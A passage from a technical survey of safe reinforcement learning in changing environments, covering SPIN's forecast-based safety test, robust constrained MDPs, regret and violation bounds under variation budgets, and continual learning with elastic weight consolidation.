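SPIN then fits a trend to the estimates and extends it. Suppose a candidate's estimates for four past episodes are 6, 7, 8 and 9, while the trusted policy earns a steady 8. A test that assumed constant conditions would reject the candidate because its average is 7.5, but a straight line through the estimates forecasts 10 for the next episode. The same test would make a more dangerous mistake if the estimates were 10, 9, 8 and 7. It would accept the candidate because the average is 8.5, even though the forecast is 6.

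The straight-line forecast is a weighted sum of the four estimates, with weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A *lower* score in the first episode therefore raises the forecast, because it increases the slope of the line. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in Prognosticator, the forecasting method that SPIN builds on, which had no safety test of its own. The paper found that minimising performance in some past episodes can help find a good future policy.

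Forecasting also amplifies noise. If each of four estimates has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard deviation is $0.5\sigma$ for their average but about $1.22\sigma$ for the forecast. SPIN therefore puts a confidence interval around the forecast and judges the candidate by the lower end. If the interval is 10 ± 1.5, the lower end is 8.5 and the candidate replaces the trusted policy, but if it is 10 ± 3, the lower end is 7 and the trusted policy stays.

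This assumes that the trusted policy will certainly earn 8. Its future performance is also uncertain, so SPIN requires the candidate's lower bound to exceed the trusted policy's *upper* bound. If the trusted policy's forecast is 8 plus or minus 1, the candidate fails the test even with the narrower interval.

### Measuring uncertainty from a single history

The environment has only one history, so SPIN can't observe how much its forecast would vary from one history to another. A *bootstrap* gets around this by generating many artificial datasets from the real one. The ordinary version draws data points at random with replacement. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) shows that the ordinary version is valid for a related kind of policy estimate if the data are plentiful and cover enough cases, which is often not so in practice. SPIN uses the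 *wild bootstrap*, which keeps the episodes in order:

1. It fits the trend and calculates how far each estimate lies from it.
2. It flips the sign of each of these errors with probability one half, and adds the results back to the trend.
3. It fits a new trend to this artificial history and makes a new forecast.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, 500 times for each safety test in the experiments, and sets the interval from the spread of the forecasts.

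For example, estimates of 7, 6, 7 and 10 have a trend line of 6, 7, 8 and 9, with errors of 1, −1, −1 and 1. Changing the signs of these errors in all 16 possible ways gives forecasts from 8 to 12. SPIN also divides each forecast's deviation by its estimated standard error. Each error stays with its own episode, so the method allows for some episodes being noisier than others, which matters because different policies may have generated the data.

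SPIN uses one part of the data to find the candidate with the highest lower bound and the rest to run the safety test. If it used the same data for both, the chosen candidate could score well by chance, a problem that also affects CASRL's planner. SPIN does reuse test data in later rounds, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tests not fully independent. They found the resulting error negligible compared with the error from assuming constant conditions.

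### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem states that the interval contains the true future performance with a probability that approaches $1-\alpha$ as the number of past episodes grows. It assumes that the performance of every policy follows

$$\rho(\pi, M_i) = \phi(i)\,w + \xi_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the MDP in episode $i$, $\phi(i)$ is a fixed list of functions of the episode number, $w$ is a list of weights, which may differ between policies, and $\xi_i$ is independent noise with mean zero. The theorem also requires that the agent's own actions don't cause the changes.

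The proof uses sine and cosine functions for $\phi$. As printed, they are $\sin(2\pi n i)$ and $\cos(2\pi n i)$, which equal 0 and 1 for every whole episode number $i$, so a program has to rescale $i first$. These functions repeat, so the theorem doesn't cover a line that rises forever, like the one in the example.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for any finite number of episodes. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a similar rule to choose how many candidate outputs a system should generate before picking the best, and its "no-harm guarantee" is also asymptotic. Finite-data guarantees exist for fixed conditions, but they need a substantial amount of data for each state-action pair, according to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper also describes a practical alternative,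 SPIBB, which changes the trusted policy only for pairs that appear often enough in the data.

Chandak and colleagues assume that performance follows a smooth trend. They don't assume only that the dynamics change slowly, because small changes in dynamics can cause large changes in performance. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, for a discounted total of 100. If wear gives it a 0.5% chance per step of breaking down for good, after which it earns −1 per step, its expected total drops to about 34. They prove that a change of this size can lower the total by at most 99.

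The assumption that performance changes smoothly over time is hard to check against knowledge of a real machine or patient. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) had no good intuition for what it meant in terms of changing dynamics and rewards. Another questioned how many real problems would satisfy it and asked how much data the method needs to be safe. In a blog post of the same title, Chandak lists the link between smooth performance and the dynamics as an open question.

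### How a sudden change defeats the test

Suppose the candidate with estimates of 6, 7, 8 and 9 is a driving policy that keeps a short following distance. The first frost comes before the fifth drive, and the policy's performance falls to 2. The earlier data contain no sign of frost, so SPIN still forecasts 10 plus or minus 1.5 and deploys the candidate. More data from before the frost would narrow the interval but not correct the forecast.

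A jump that has already happened can also mislead the test. If a candidate's performance rises from 4 to 8 and stays there, the estimates are 4, 4, 8 and 8, and the straight line again forecasts 10. None of the 16 combinations of signs gives a forecast below 8.8. The candidate would therefore replace a trusted policy that earns a steady 8.5, even though the candidate will earn only 8. Chandak suggests testing statistically how well the trend fits, which might reveal this jump but couldn't predict the frost.

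Even without jumps, the guarantee covers only one update at a time, so the chance of deploying a worse policy at least once grows as updates accumulate.

### Error rates in the experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests change with the seasons. The trusted policy was close to the best for the starting conditions, and $\alpha$ was 5%. They averaged the results over 1,000 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. The table shows how often each method ran a policy worse than the trusted one, with the normalised improvement in reward in brackets. Higher speeds mean that the user's interests change faster.

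| Method | No change | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |

The test that assumes no change made the most errors when change was slowest. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow while the average becomes outdated. Faster change makes past performance more variable, which widens the intervals, so the test keeps the trusted policy more often.

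SPIN's safety comes mainly from its test. When the search maximised the average forecast instead of the lower bound, error rates hardly changed (4.9% to 7.1% under changing conditions). Once conditions changed, SPIN earned about as much reward with the test as without it.

SPIN still exceeded its 5% target at the two higher speeds, and with so many runs this is unlikely to be chance. The trend model was deliberately too simple in some settings, and the guarantee doesn't hold exactly for finite data. The published pseudocode also halves $\alpha$ twice, so if the experiments followed it, the real target was about 2.5%. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports a similar certify-or-keep rule whose error rate under fixed conditions stayed at or below 5% across more than 2,000 repetitions.

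The error rate also counts a decision as safe whenever SPIN keeps the trusted policy. If SPIN ran a new policy half the time, an error rate of 6.6% would mean that about 13% of the new policies it ran were worse than the trusted one.

A second experiment used a simulated diabetes patient whose body parameters moved back and forth between two known configurations. The policy set two numbers in a formula for the insulin dose before meals, and each episode was one day. The true performance trend was unknown and might not have met the smoothness assumption. SPIN's error rate stayed near the 5% target, while the error rate of the test that assumed no change did not. Both methods improved reward by similar amounts. An error meant a lower average reward than under the doctor's prescription, so a single day of dangerously low glucose would not count as an error. The diabetes shield of Kwon, Lamp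 and Feng, by contrast, acts on glucose directly. Both environments changed in cycles, so neither experiment tested a sudden change.

### Later work on forecasts and harm

SPIN forecasts only an average. The UnO method, from *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021), bounds the whole distribution of total reward. It uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that the total falls below each possible value, then uses those probabilities to derive bounds on the mean, quantiles and CVaR. An operator could then reject a candidate policy that has a good average but poor results in the worst 5% of cases.

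UnO can forecast these probabilities when conditions change smoothly, and it has a separate bound for sudden changes. If old data show that the chance of a disastrous total is at most 3%, and a change in conditions can raise any such probability by at most 5 percentage points, the new chance is at most 8%. The operator has to know that 5-point limit in advance. UnO's estimates also become exponentially noisier as episodes get longer.

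If the operator knows when a jump occurred, data from after it can help evaluate the new policy. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) found that pooling old and new data can bias estimates so much that confidence intervals become invalid. The paper's method uses old data only to predict rewards, then corrects the predictions with a small new sample. It estimates current performance, so someone must first collect data under the new conditions.

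Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that fitting a trend with a simple curve in time extrapolates poorly, and that splitting the data into many periods leaves too little in each. They instead give weight to past data from matching times, such as earlier Mondays when forecasting a Monday. On video recommendation data, policies trained this way had an average estimated value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator. But the standard deviations across ten runs were about 0.6, so the difference could be due to chance. The method also has no safety test.

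All these forecasts can fail if the agent causes the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 8 a day for walking or 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers future rewards for both. If each day of running cuts rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs receives less than 8 a day after 23 days. Data from a robot that mostly walked would show only a slow decline, so SPIN could approve a policy that runs. The paper's method, OPEN, also estimates how each policy affects later episodes. In a test of this kind, it correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once the robot ran more often. OPEN assumes that the way performance responds to the agent's behaviour stays fixed, even as performance changes.

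## Guarantees that need only a limit on change

Forecasts like SPIN's fail when the future doesn't follow the trend. A designer can avoid both forecasting and identifying the context by assuming a limit on what may change. One option is to list the conditions that could occur and prepare for the worst of them. The other is to assume a cap on total change over the agent's lifetime and let the agent keep relearning.

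### Preparing for the worst model in a set

A *robust constrained MDP* replaces the single transition probability of a CMDP with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. The agent doesn't know which is correct and never tries to find out. It solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

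Among the policies that meet the cost limit under every model in the set, the agent picks the one with the highest worst-case reward.

If the set contains a dry road and a wet one, the braking car must keep the wet-road gap of about 33 metres on every drive, but it needs no time to react when rain starts. Adding ice to the set would raise the gap to 115 metres in all weather.

Algorithms for ordinary CMDPs often penalize violations by subtracting the excess cost, times a *multiplier*, from the reward. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the cost limit and falls while it stays below. This is called *primal-dual learning*. It works well because, if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, there is a multiplier for which the highest penalized reward equals the highest reward of any safe policy. This property is called strong duality.

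Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that strong duality can fail in robust constrained problems, which means that no penalty weight on the constraint gives the penalized problem the same optimal value as the original. In their counterexample, an agent earns reward by staying at home but must also make some trips, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward is lowest when trips succeed often, but the trip requirement is hardest to meet when they succeed rarely, so no single model is the worst case for both.

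The published example requires a discounted trip total of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so its numbers can't be right. The argument works if the requirement is 1/9. The best policy then attempts a trip 47% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.70, while the Lagrangian method gives 1.73. At the critical value of the multiplier, the two best choices are never to travel, which breaks the requirement, and always to try, which exceeds it.

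Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, works without Lagrange multipliers. It applies CRPO, the method that Khattar and colleagues ran on each task, to worst-case costs and rewards, and keeps the best policy found so far that met the limits. In one test, agents trained on a grid where every move succeeded and then had to cross it when moves could slip. CRPO learned the shortest path, where a slip could lead into an obstacle, while RRPO learned a longer and safer one. In another test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. When gravity rose by 20%, RRPO had much lower costs than CRPO.

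The theorem for RRPO is weaker than the formula suggests. After $T$ updates, the lost reward and the worst-case excess over the limit are both at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + c,$$

where $c$ is the largest distance between any two models in the set. Training shrinks only the first term. The more the conditions in the set differ, the further the final policy may exceed the limit. If the same action leads to a certain stop on a dry road and a certain crash on a wet one, $c$ has its maximum value of 1. The first version of the paper left this term out, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after a public discussion with other researchers.

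### A robust policy that meets the limit exactly

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for its algorithm, RNPG, which minimises the objective. Each update reduces the larger of two numbers, the worst-case objective divided by a large constant and the worst-case excess over a slightly tightened limit. The division keeps the first number small, so a real breach of the limit takes priority. If the best policy meets the limit with a known margin to spare, RNPG finds a policy that meets it under every model in the set and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) introduced EpiRC-PGS, the first algorithm guaranteed to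 find a near-optimal policy, which needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates.

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with EpiRC-PGS on a river with six islands, where a swimmer earns rewards at either bank but faces more dangerous water downstream. RNPG was the only method to find a policy within the safety limit. It took 49 seconds, compared with 191 to 290 seconds for EpiRC-PGS. On a randomly generated problem with 15 states, RNPG also met the limit and earned more reward.

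The proof assumes that $\gamma\,p(s' \mid s,a) \le \beta\,p_0(s' \mid s,a)$ for some $\beta$ below 1, where $p_0$ is the training simulator's model and $p$ is any other model in the set. With a discount factor of 0.99, this means no outcome can be more than about 1% more likely than in the simulator. If the simulator gives a crash a probability of 1%, the proof covers a real probability of at most 1.01%, which excludes almost any change in the weather. This is much stricter than Ganguly and colleagues' explanation of the assumption, which is that the simulator must give every possible event some probability. They didn't enforce the assumption in their experiments, so the experiments are better evidence for RNPG under larger changes than the theorem is.

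The guarantee also depends on which models are in the set. Ganguly and colleagues mainly use all models within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulator. This divergence is infinite if a model allows an outcome that the simulator rules out. If the car always stops in time in a dry-road simulator, the set therefore contains no model in which it can crash, however large the divergence limit.

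### The dispute over excessive caution

Critics of worst-case training, such as Biedenkapp, say it makes agents too conservative in ordinary conditions. RRPO's longer path has this drawback, since every extra step has a reward of −0.1 even when the ground isn't slippery. But on the hill, RRPO still reached the goal under normal gravity.

Much of the caution comes from using *rectangular* sets, as most algorithms do, which let the worst case differ independently for each state and action. Suppose a route has ten stretches of road, each with an expected cost of 0.01 normally and 0.1 when icy, and at most two are ever icy on the same day. The route's true worst-case expected cost is then 0.28. A rectangular set also allows all ten to be icy at once, which raises the worst case to 1.0. A cost limit of 0.5 would therefore rule out the route, even though its expected cost never exceeds that limit.

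Ma and colleagues cite several papers that reduce this pessimism by linking the uncertainty in different states. But Ganguly and colleagues point out that without rectangularity, even computing a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every problem. Designers therefore often accept extra caution to keep the problem solvable. That may be reasonable when conditions vary little, but a car that always drove as if there might be ice would be of little use on a busy road.

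### Learning under a variation budget

An online learner doesn't have to prepare for conditions that haven't occurred yet. Its guarantee depends on a *variation budget*, an upper limit on the total change over all $K$ episodes. In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) compare each episode with the next. For each step, they take the largest changes in reward, safety signal and transition probabilities over all states and actions, then add these up across all steps and episodes. Suppose the weather changes once, and at each of ten steps the probability of stopping falls from 1 to 0 while the probability of crashing rises from 0 to 1. These two changes add up to 2 per step, so the weather change uses 20 units of the budget. The budget doesn't restrict when changes happen or how abrupt they are.

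Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, gave the first algorithm with proved bounds for CMDPs in which rewards, safety and dynamics all change. They express safety as a *utility* $g$, whose expected total over the $H$ steps of an episode must be at least $b$. This is equivalent to capping a cost. In each episode, their algorithm, PROPD-PPO, does the following:

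1. It makes actions with high estimated value more likely:
$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{k-1}(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,[Q_r(s,a) + \mu\,Q_g(s,a)]\big).$$
Here $Q_r$ and $Q_g$ are the estimated future reward and utility, $\mu$ is the multiplier and $\alpha$ is a learning rate.
2. It runs this policy for one episode.
3. It changes the multiplier by $\eta(b - V_g)$, where $V_g$ is the latest estimate of the policy's total utility and $\eta$ is a step size. It keeps $\mu$ between 0 and $2H/\xi$, where $\xi$ is a margin by which some policy can exceed the safety requirement in every episode.
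4. It fits new estimates to the data and adds a bonus that is largest where data is scarce.

The bonus makes the estimates optimistic, so an untested action looks both more rewarding and safer than the data suggests. This encourages the agent to explore, but it also leads the agent to try some dangerous actions before it has enough data to rule them out.

PROPD-PPO discards its data at fixed intervals to keep up with change. At other fixed intervals, it resets the policy so that every action is equally likely. Suppose there are 16 states, four actions, ten steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, and that the budgets for changes in the environment and in the best policy are both 20. The published settings then discard data about every 635 episodes and reset the policy about every 40, or about 250 times in total. On the first drive after each reset, the car chooses at random between braking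 and accelerating.

The multiplier also reacts slowly. With 10,000 episodes, $\eta$ is 0.01. If each episode after a change falls short of the requirement by 1, the multiplier takes 100 episodes to rise by 1. The agent also discards its data on a schedule that isn't tied to actual changes. If the weather changes just after the agent has discarded its data, the estimates can mix data from wet and dry roads for hundreds of episodes.

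### The exact bounds

Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best safe policy for each episode. With finitely many states, PROPD-PPO's regret and total violation are both, with high probability, at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\xi^{-1}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{2/3}|\mathcal{A}|^{1/3}H^{5/2}K^{2/3}(B_\Delta+B_*)^{1/3}\Big),$$

where $B_\Delta$ is the environment's budget, $B_*$ is the budget for the best policy, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The agent needs to know both budgets, or upper limits on them, as well as the margin $\xi$.

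For large state spaces, Ding and Lavaei assume that rewards, utilities and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Both bounds then become

$$\tilde O\Big(\xi^{-1}\,d^{9/8}H^{5/2}K^{3/4}(\sqrt{d}\,B_\Delta+B_*)^{1/3}\Big).$$

If no margin exists, the agent can instead use limits on how much the utility and dynamics change between restarts, which removes the factor $\xi^{-1}$. Ding and Lavaei suggest this for supply chains and energy systems, where demand forecasts are often available. With finitely many states, the designer also has to choose between less regret and less violation. At one extreme, regret grows as $K^{2/3}$ and violation as $K^{5/6}$, and at the other, both grow as $K^{3/4}$.

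All these bounds are *sublinear*: they grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. The total violation can still grow indefinitely. A bound of $K^{3/4}$ allows 1,000 units of violation over 10,000 episodes, or 0.1 per episode, and a million units over 100 million episodes, or 0.01 per episode. If each crash counts as one unit, the 1,000 units allow 1,000 crashes beyond those that the limit already permits, and all of them could happen just after the weather changes.

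The other factors make the bound much weaker. In the example with 16 states, with $\xi = 1$ and the hidden constants ignored, the finite-state bound falls below the largest possible violation only after about 1.3 billion episodes. This assumes that the budgets stay fixed however long the agent runs. If the weather changes in a fixed share of drives, the budgets grow in proportion to $K$. The bound then contains $K^{2/3}$ times the cube root of $K$, so it grows at least in proportion to $K$ and the guarantee is lost.

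### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Ding and Lavaei define violation as

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(b - V_g^{\pi_k}\big)\Big),$$

where $V_g^{\pi_k}$ is the policy's true expected utility in episode $k$. As in Khattar and colleagues' average over tasks, a result that is safer than required can cancel an unsafe one. Suppose the braking car may have at most 0.1 expected crashes per drive and keeps its 20-metre gap on 100 drives, ten of them wet. Each wet drive exceeds the limit by 0.9 and each dry one is 0.1 below it. The wet drives add 9, the dry drives subtract 9, and the total violation is zero after ten crashes. Counting only positive excess gives 9.

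Ding and Lavaei defend their definition with the example of supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand have to balance only in the long run. That makes sense for goods and energy that can be stored, but Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* that it doesn't make sense for crashes, because avoiding a collision today does not undo one that happened yesterday. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) add in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can alternate between safe and unsafe policies and still have zero total violation, and that researchers have seen this happen in practice.

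Wei and colleagues' "zero constraint violation" depends on such cancellation. Their algorithm aims for slightly more utility than required, so that the surplus makes up for unsafe episodes. Like PROPD-PPO, it uses a multiplier, optimistic bonuses and regular restarts. It is *model-free*, meaning that it learns the value of each action directly instead of estimating transition probabilities. This saves memory, with tables on the order of 640 entries instead of 10,240 in the 16-state example.

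The result holds only for a sufficiently large number of episodes. With 16 states, four actions, ten steps, a margin of 1 and a variation budget of 1, the published condition requires more than $10^{57}$ episodes. In a simulated grid world that changed over time, however, the algorithm quickly learned to meet the constraint, while a method that ignored safety and another that assumed a fixed environment did not.

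Wei and colleagues also showed how to proceed without knowing the budget, a problem Ding and Lavaei had left open. Their second algorithm divides the episodes into blocks and tries a different guess at the budget in each. It scores a guess mainly by the reward earned, but only if the block as a whole met the safety requirement. It is then more likely to choose high-scoring guesses in later blocks. The bound on regret is higher than when the budget is known.

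Stradi and colleagues measure violation by counting only positive excess over the cost limit. They allow rewards and costs to change from one episode to the next, but the transition probabilities must stay fixed. Their setting can therefore represent a wet road making a short gap more costly, but not the longer stopping distance. They measure change by the *corruption* $C$, the sum of each episode's distance from one fixed reference environment. Regret and violation are both at most of order $\sqrt{K} + C$, even if the agent doesn't know $C$.

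| Method | Regret | Violation | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, finitely many states | $K^{2/3}$ | $K^{2/3}$ | yes |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | $K^{4/5}$ | 0 for very large $K$ | yes |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | $K^{8/9}$ | 0 for even larger $K$ | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt{K} + C$ | $\sqrt{K} + C$ | no |

The first three rows are for fixed budgets. With 10,000 episodes, $\sqrt{K}$ is 100, while $K^{8/9}$ is about 3,600. But corruption and variation budgets are small for different kinds of change. Suppose the cost of one action rises by 1 in wet weather. If 50 isolated drives out of 10,000 are wet, the corruption is 50, but the variation is 100 because it counts each change into and out of wet weather. If the first 5,000 drives are dry and the rest are wet, the variation is only 1 but the corruption is 5,000. Stradi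 and colleagues' bound is therefore useful for rare exceptions but guarantees little under lasting change.

The two kinds of regret aren't directly comparable either. Stradi and colleagues compare the agent with a single policy that meets the limits on average over all episodes. Ding and Lavaei compare it with a policy that can change every episode but must be safe in each one.

### Why no algorithm can handle arbitrary change

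Some limit on change, or a lower standard of comparison, is unavoidable. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that if an opponent chooses the conditions, an agent can't always do as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight while also meeting a constraint on average. Their counterexample is a small game. With driving labels added, it looks like this:

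| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Drive slowly | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The driver's average penalty must not stay above zero in the long run. The opponent keeps the weather wet until the driver has driven fast on at most three quarters of all days so far. It then sends an equal number of dry days and starts again.

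Suppose the driver reaches that point after 400 wet days, having driven fast on 300 of them. The average penalty is then 0.5, well over the limit. If the driver had refused to slow down, the rain would have continued and the penalty would have stayed above 0.5. Then 400 dry days follow, and the driver goes fast on all of them. Someone who drove fast on all 800 days would have had an average reward of 1 and an average penalty of zero, while the driver's average reward is only 0.75. The slow days were unnecessary, but on day 400 the driver couldn't know that dry days were coming.

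The opponent can repeat this forever. Mannor and colleagues show that the driver's average reward keeps returning to 7/8 or less at times when the best policy in hindsight averages 1. The proof covers every strategy that meets the constraint, so a better learning algorithm wouldn't help.

Later papers get around the result by changing one of its conditions. Mannor and colleagues themselves lowered the target, proving that an agent can always reach the *convex hull* of the best reward in hindsight, which is roughly the highest curve without upward bulges that fits beneath that reward. In the driving game with half the days wet, this lowers the target from 1 to 0.5. With a single constraint, no agent can always reach a higher target.

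*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) instead restricts the reference policy, which must meet the budget over every window of a chosen length, not just over the whole run. Always driving fast breaks the limit during the 400 wet days, so with a shorter window that policy no longer qualifies. Ding and Lavaei's reference policy must be safe in every episode, which has a similar effect. In the game, it would drive fast on dry days and on half of the wet ones, for an average reward of 0.5.

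Stradi and colleagues keep the demanding reference policy but let their bound grow with the amount of change, $C$. When half the days are wet, $C$ is proportional to the number of days, so the bound is linear and doesn't contradict the impossibility result. They also describe an earlier method for arbitrary changes that keeps violation sublinear when cancellation is allowed, but guarantees only a fraction of the best reward.

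### What zero violation requires in a fixed environment

Even if nothing changes, an agent that starts with no information about which actions are dangerous can't be safe from its first episode. Liu and colleagues therefore give the agent a policy known to be safe with some margin. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about rewards but, unlike PROPD-PPO, pessimistic about safety. It assumes the highest cost that is plausible given the data.

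At first the agent runs only the known safe policy. Once its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is low enough, it can choose any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode. The main term of the regret bound grows as $\sqrt{K}$ divided by the safe policy's margin, which is the limit minus that policy's cost. If the limit is 0.1, a safe policy with a cost of 0.02 has a margin of 0.08. One with a cost of 0.09 has a margin of 0.01, which makes the main term eight times as large.

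The pessimism can be extreme. With 16 states, four actions, ten steps, a margin of 0.08 and 95% confidence, an agent using the published formula would follow the known safe policy for more than 60 billion episodes, staying safe because it tried nothing new. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, provides the same guarantee with less pessimistic estimates, which reduces the main term of the regret bound by a factor of about 13 for a problem of this size. It still requires a known safe policy and that policy's expected cost.

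Liu and colleagues also analyse an agent that knows the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. For this case, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a bound that doesn't grow with $K$. Some episodes may be unsafe while the agent learns, and safe episodes again cancel unsafe ones in the total.

Like Vignola and colleagues' proof, these results don't carry over to a changing environment, because they combine data from all episodes. The known safe policy would also have to be safe in all conditions, as a robust policy is. Ding and Lavaei think it is difficult or impossible to guarantee little or no violation without knowing how the environment will change, so they promise safety only in the long run.

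## Whether agents remember to be safe after a change

PROPD-PPO adapts to change by discarding old data and resetting its policy, so it also loses what it has learned about conditions that may return. A neural network can lose this knowledge even without a reset, because training on new conditions changes the weights that earlier skills depend on. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. While meta-learning prepares an agent for new tasks, *continual* reinforcement learning also aims to preserve its abilities on earlier ones. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey and colleagues tested whether agents also retain safe behaviour.

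### Safety on earlier tasks as well as the current one

Coursey and colleagues treat each set of conditions as a task with its own dynamics, rewards, costs and cost limits. While the agent trains on task $\tau$, it should find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $V_\tau(\pi)$ that satisfies

$$V_\kappa(\pi) \ge V_\kappa(\pi_\kappa^*) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,$$

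$$C_\kappa(\pi) \le d_\kappa \quad \text{for every earlier task } \kappa \text{ and for } \tau \text{ itself}.$$

Here $\pi_\kappa^*$ is the optimal policy for task $\kappa$, $C_\kappa(\pi)$ is the expected cost of $\pi$ in that task, and $d_\kappa$ is the limit. The agent may give up at most $\epsilon$ of the reward it could earn on an earlier task, but it must still meet the earlier cost limits in full. For example, a car that trained on wet roads and now trains on dry ones must keep a policy that would be safe on wet roads, even though it no longer collects data on them.

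The two conditions can conflict if the policy can't distinguish the tasks. On dry roads, the braking car earns less reward with its 33-metre wet-road gap than with a 20-metre gap. If the lost reward exceeds $\epsilon$, no single gap meets the definition.

### Two damaged robots and a coffee mug

The first benchmark uses the half-cheetah, the running robot with a speed limit of about 3.21 m/s that loses or regains a leg every million steps. The second uses a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit of about 2.62 m/s, which loses or regains two legs at a time on the same schedule. Both robots incur a cost of 1 for each step over the limit. They start intact, lose their back limbs, regain them, lose their front limbs, and so on through eight periods.

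In the third benchmark, a robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer. It trains for 2 million steps on each task and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random position that the agent can observe. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying flat adds 90 per step. The episode continues after the mug falls, so if the arm knocks it flat at step 100 of 500 and leaves it there, the total cost is about 36,000.

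In all three benchmarks, an incompetent agent can be safe. A cheetah that has forgotten how to run can't break the speed limit, and an arm that stays still can't tip the mug. A low cost is therefore good evidence of safe behaviour only if the agent is also doing its task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The method that Coursey and colleagues build on comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) attaches a kind of spring to each weight in the network, which pulls the weight back towards its old value. The springs are stiffer for weights that mattered more to the earlier task. After task A, the algorithm stores the value $w_i^A$ of each weight, and during task B it minimises

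$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(w_i - w_i^A\big)^2.$$

$L_B$ is the ordinary training loss for task B, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The stiffness $F_i$ is an entry of the *Fisher information matrix*, which the algorithm estimates from recorded decisions in task A. For the $n$th decision, it computes the slope

$$g_{n,i} = \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial w_i}$$

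at the stored weights, and $F_i$ is the average of $g_{n,i}^2$ over all these decisions.

$F_i$ is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the recorded actions. If $\lambda$ is 10, moving a weight with $F_i = 4$ by 0.5 adds 5 to the loss, while moving a weight with $F_i = 0.01$ by the same amount adds only 0.0125. The network therefore learns task B mainly by changing weights with a small $F_i$.

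The formula comes from Bayes' rule. What the network learned from task A becomes the prior belief about its weights when task B begins. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this belief by a bell curve for each weight, centred on $w_i^A$ and with precision proportional to $F_i$. Taking the negative logarithm of each bell curve gives a quadratic penalty. The approximation ignores interactions between weights and is accurate only near the old solution.

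EWC protects the behavior the agent had at the end of task A, whether or not it was safe, because $F_i$ measures only how strongly a weight affects the agent's actions.

### Adding safety to EWC

Both of Coursey and colleagues' new methods combine EWC with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The first, Safe EWC, subtracts the safety cost from the reward:

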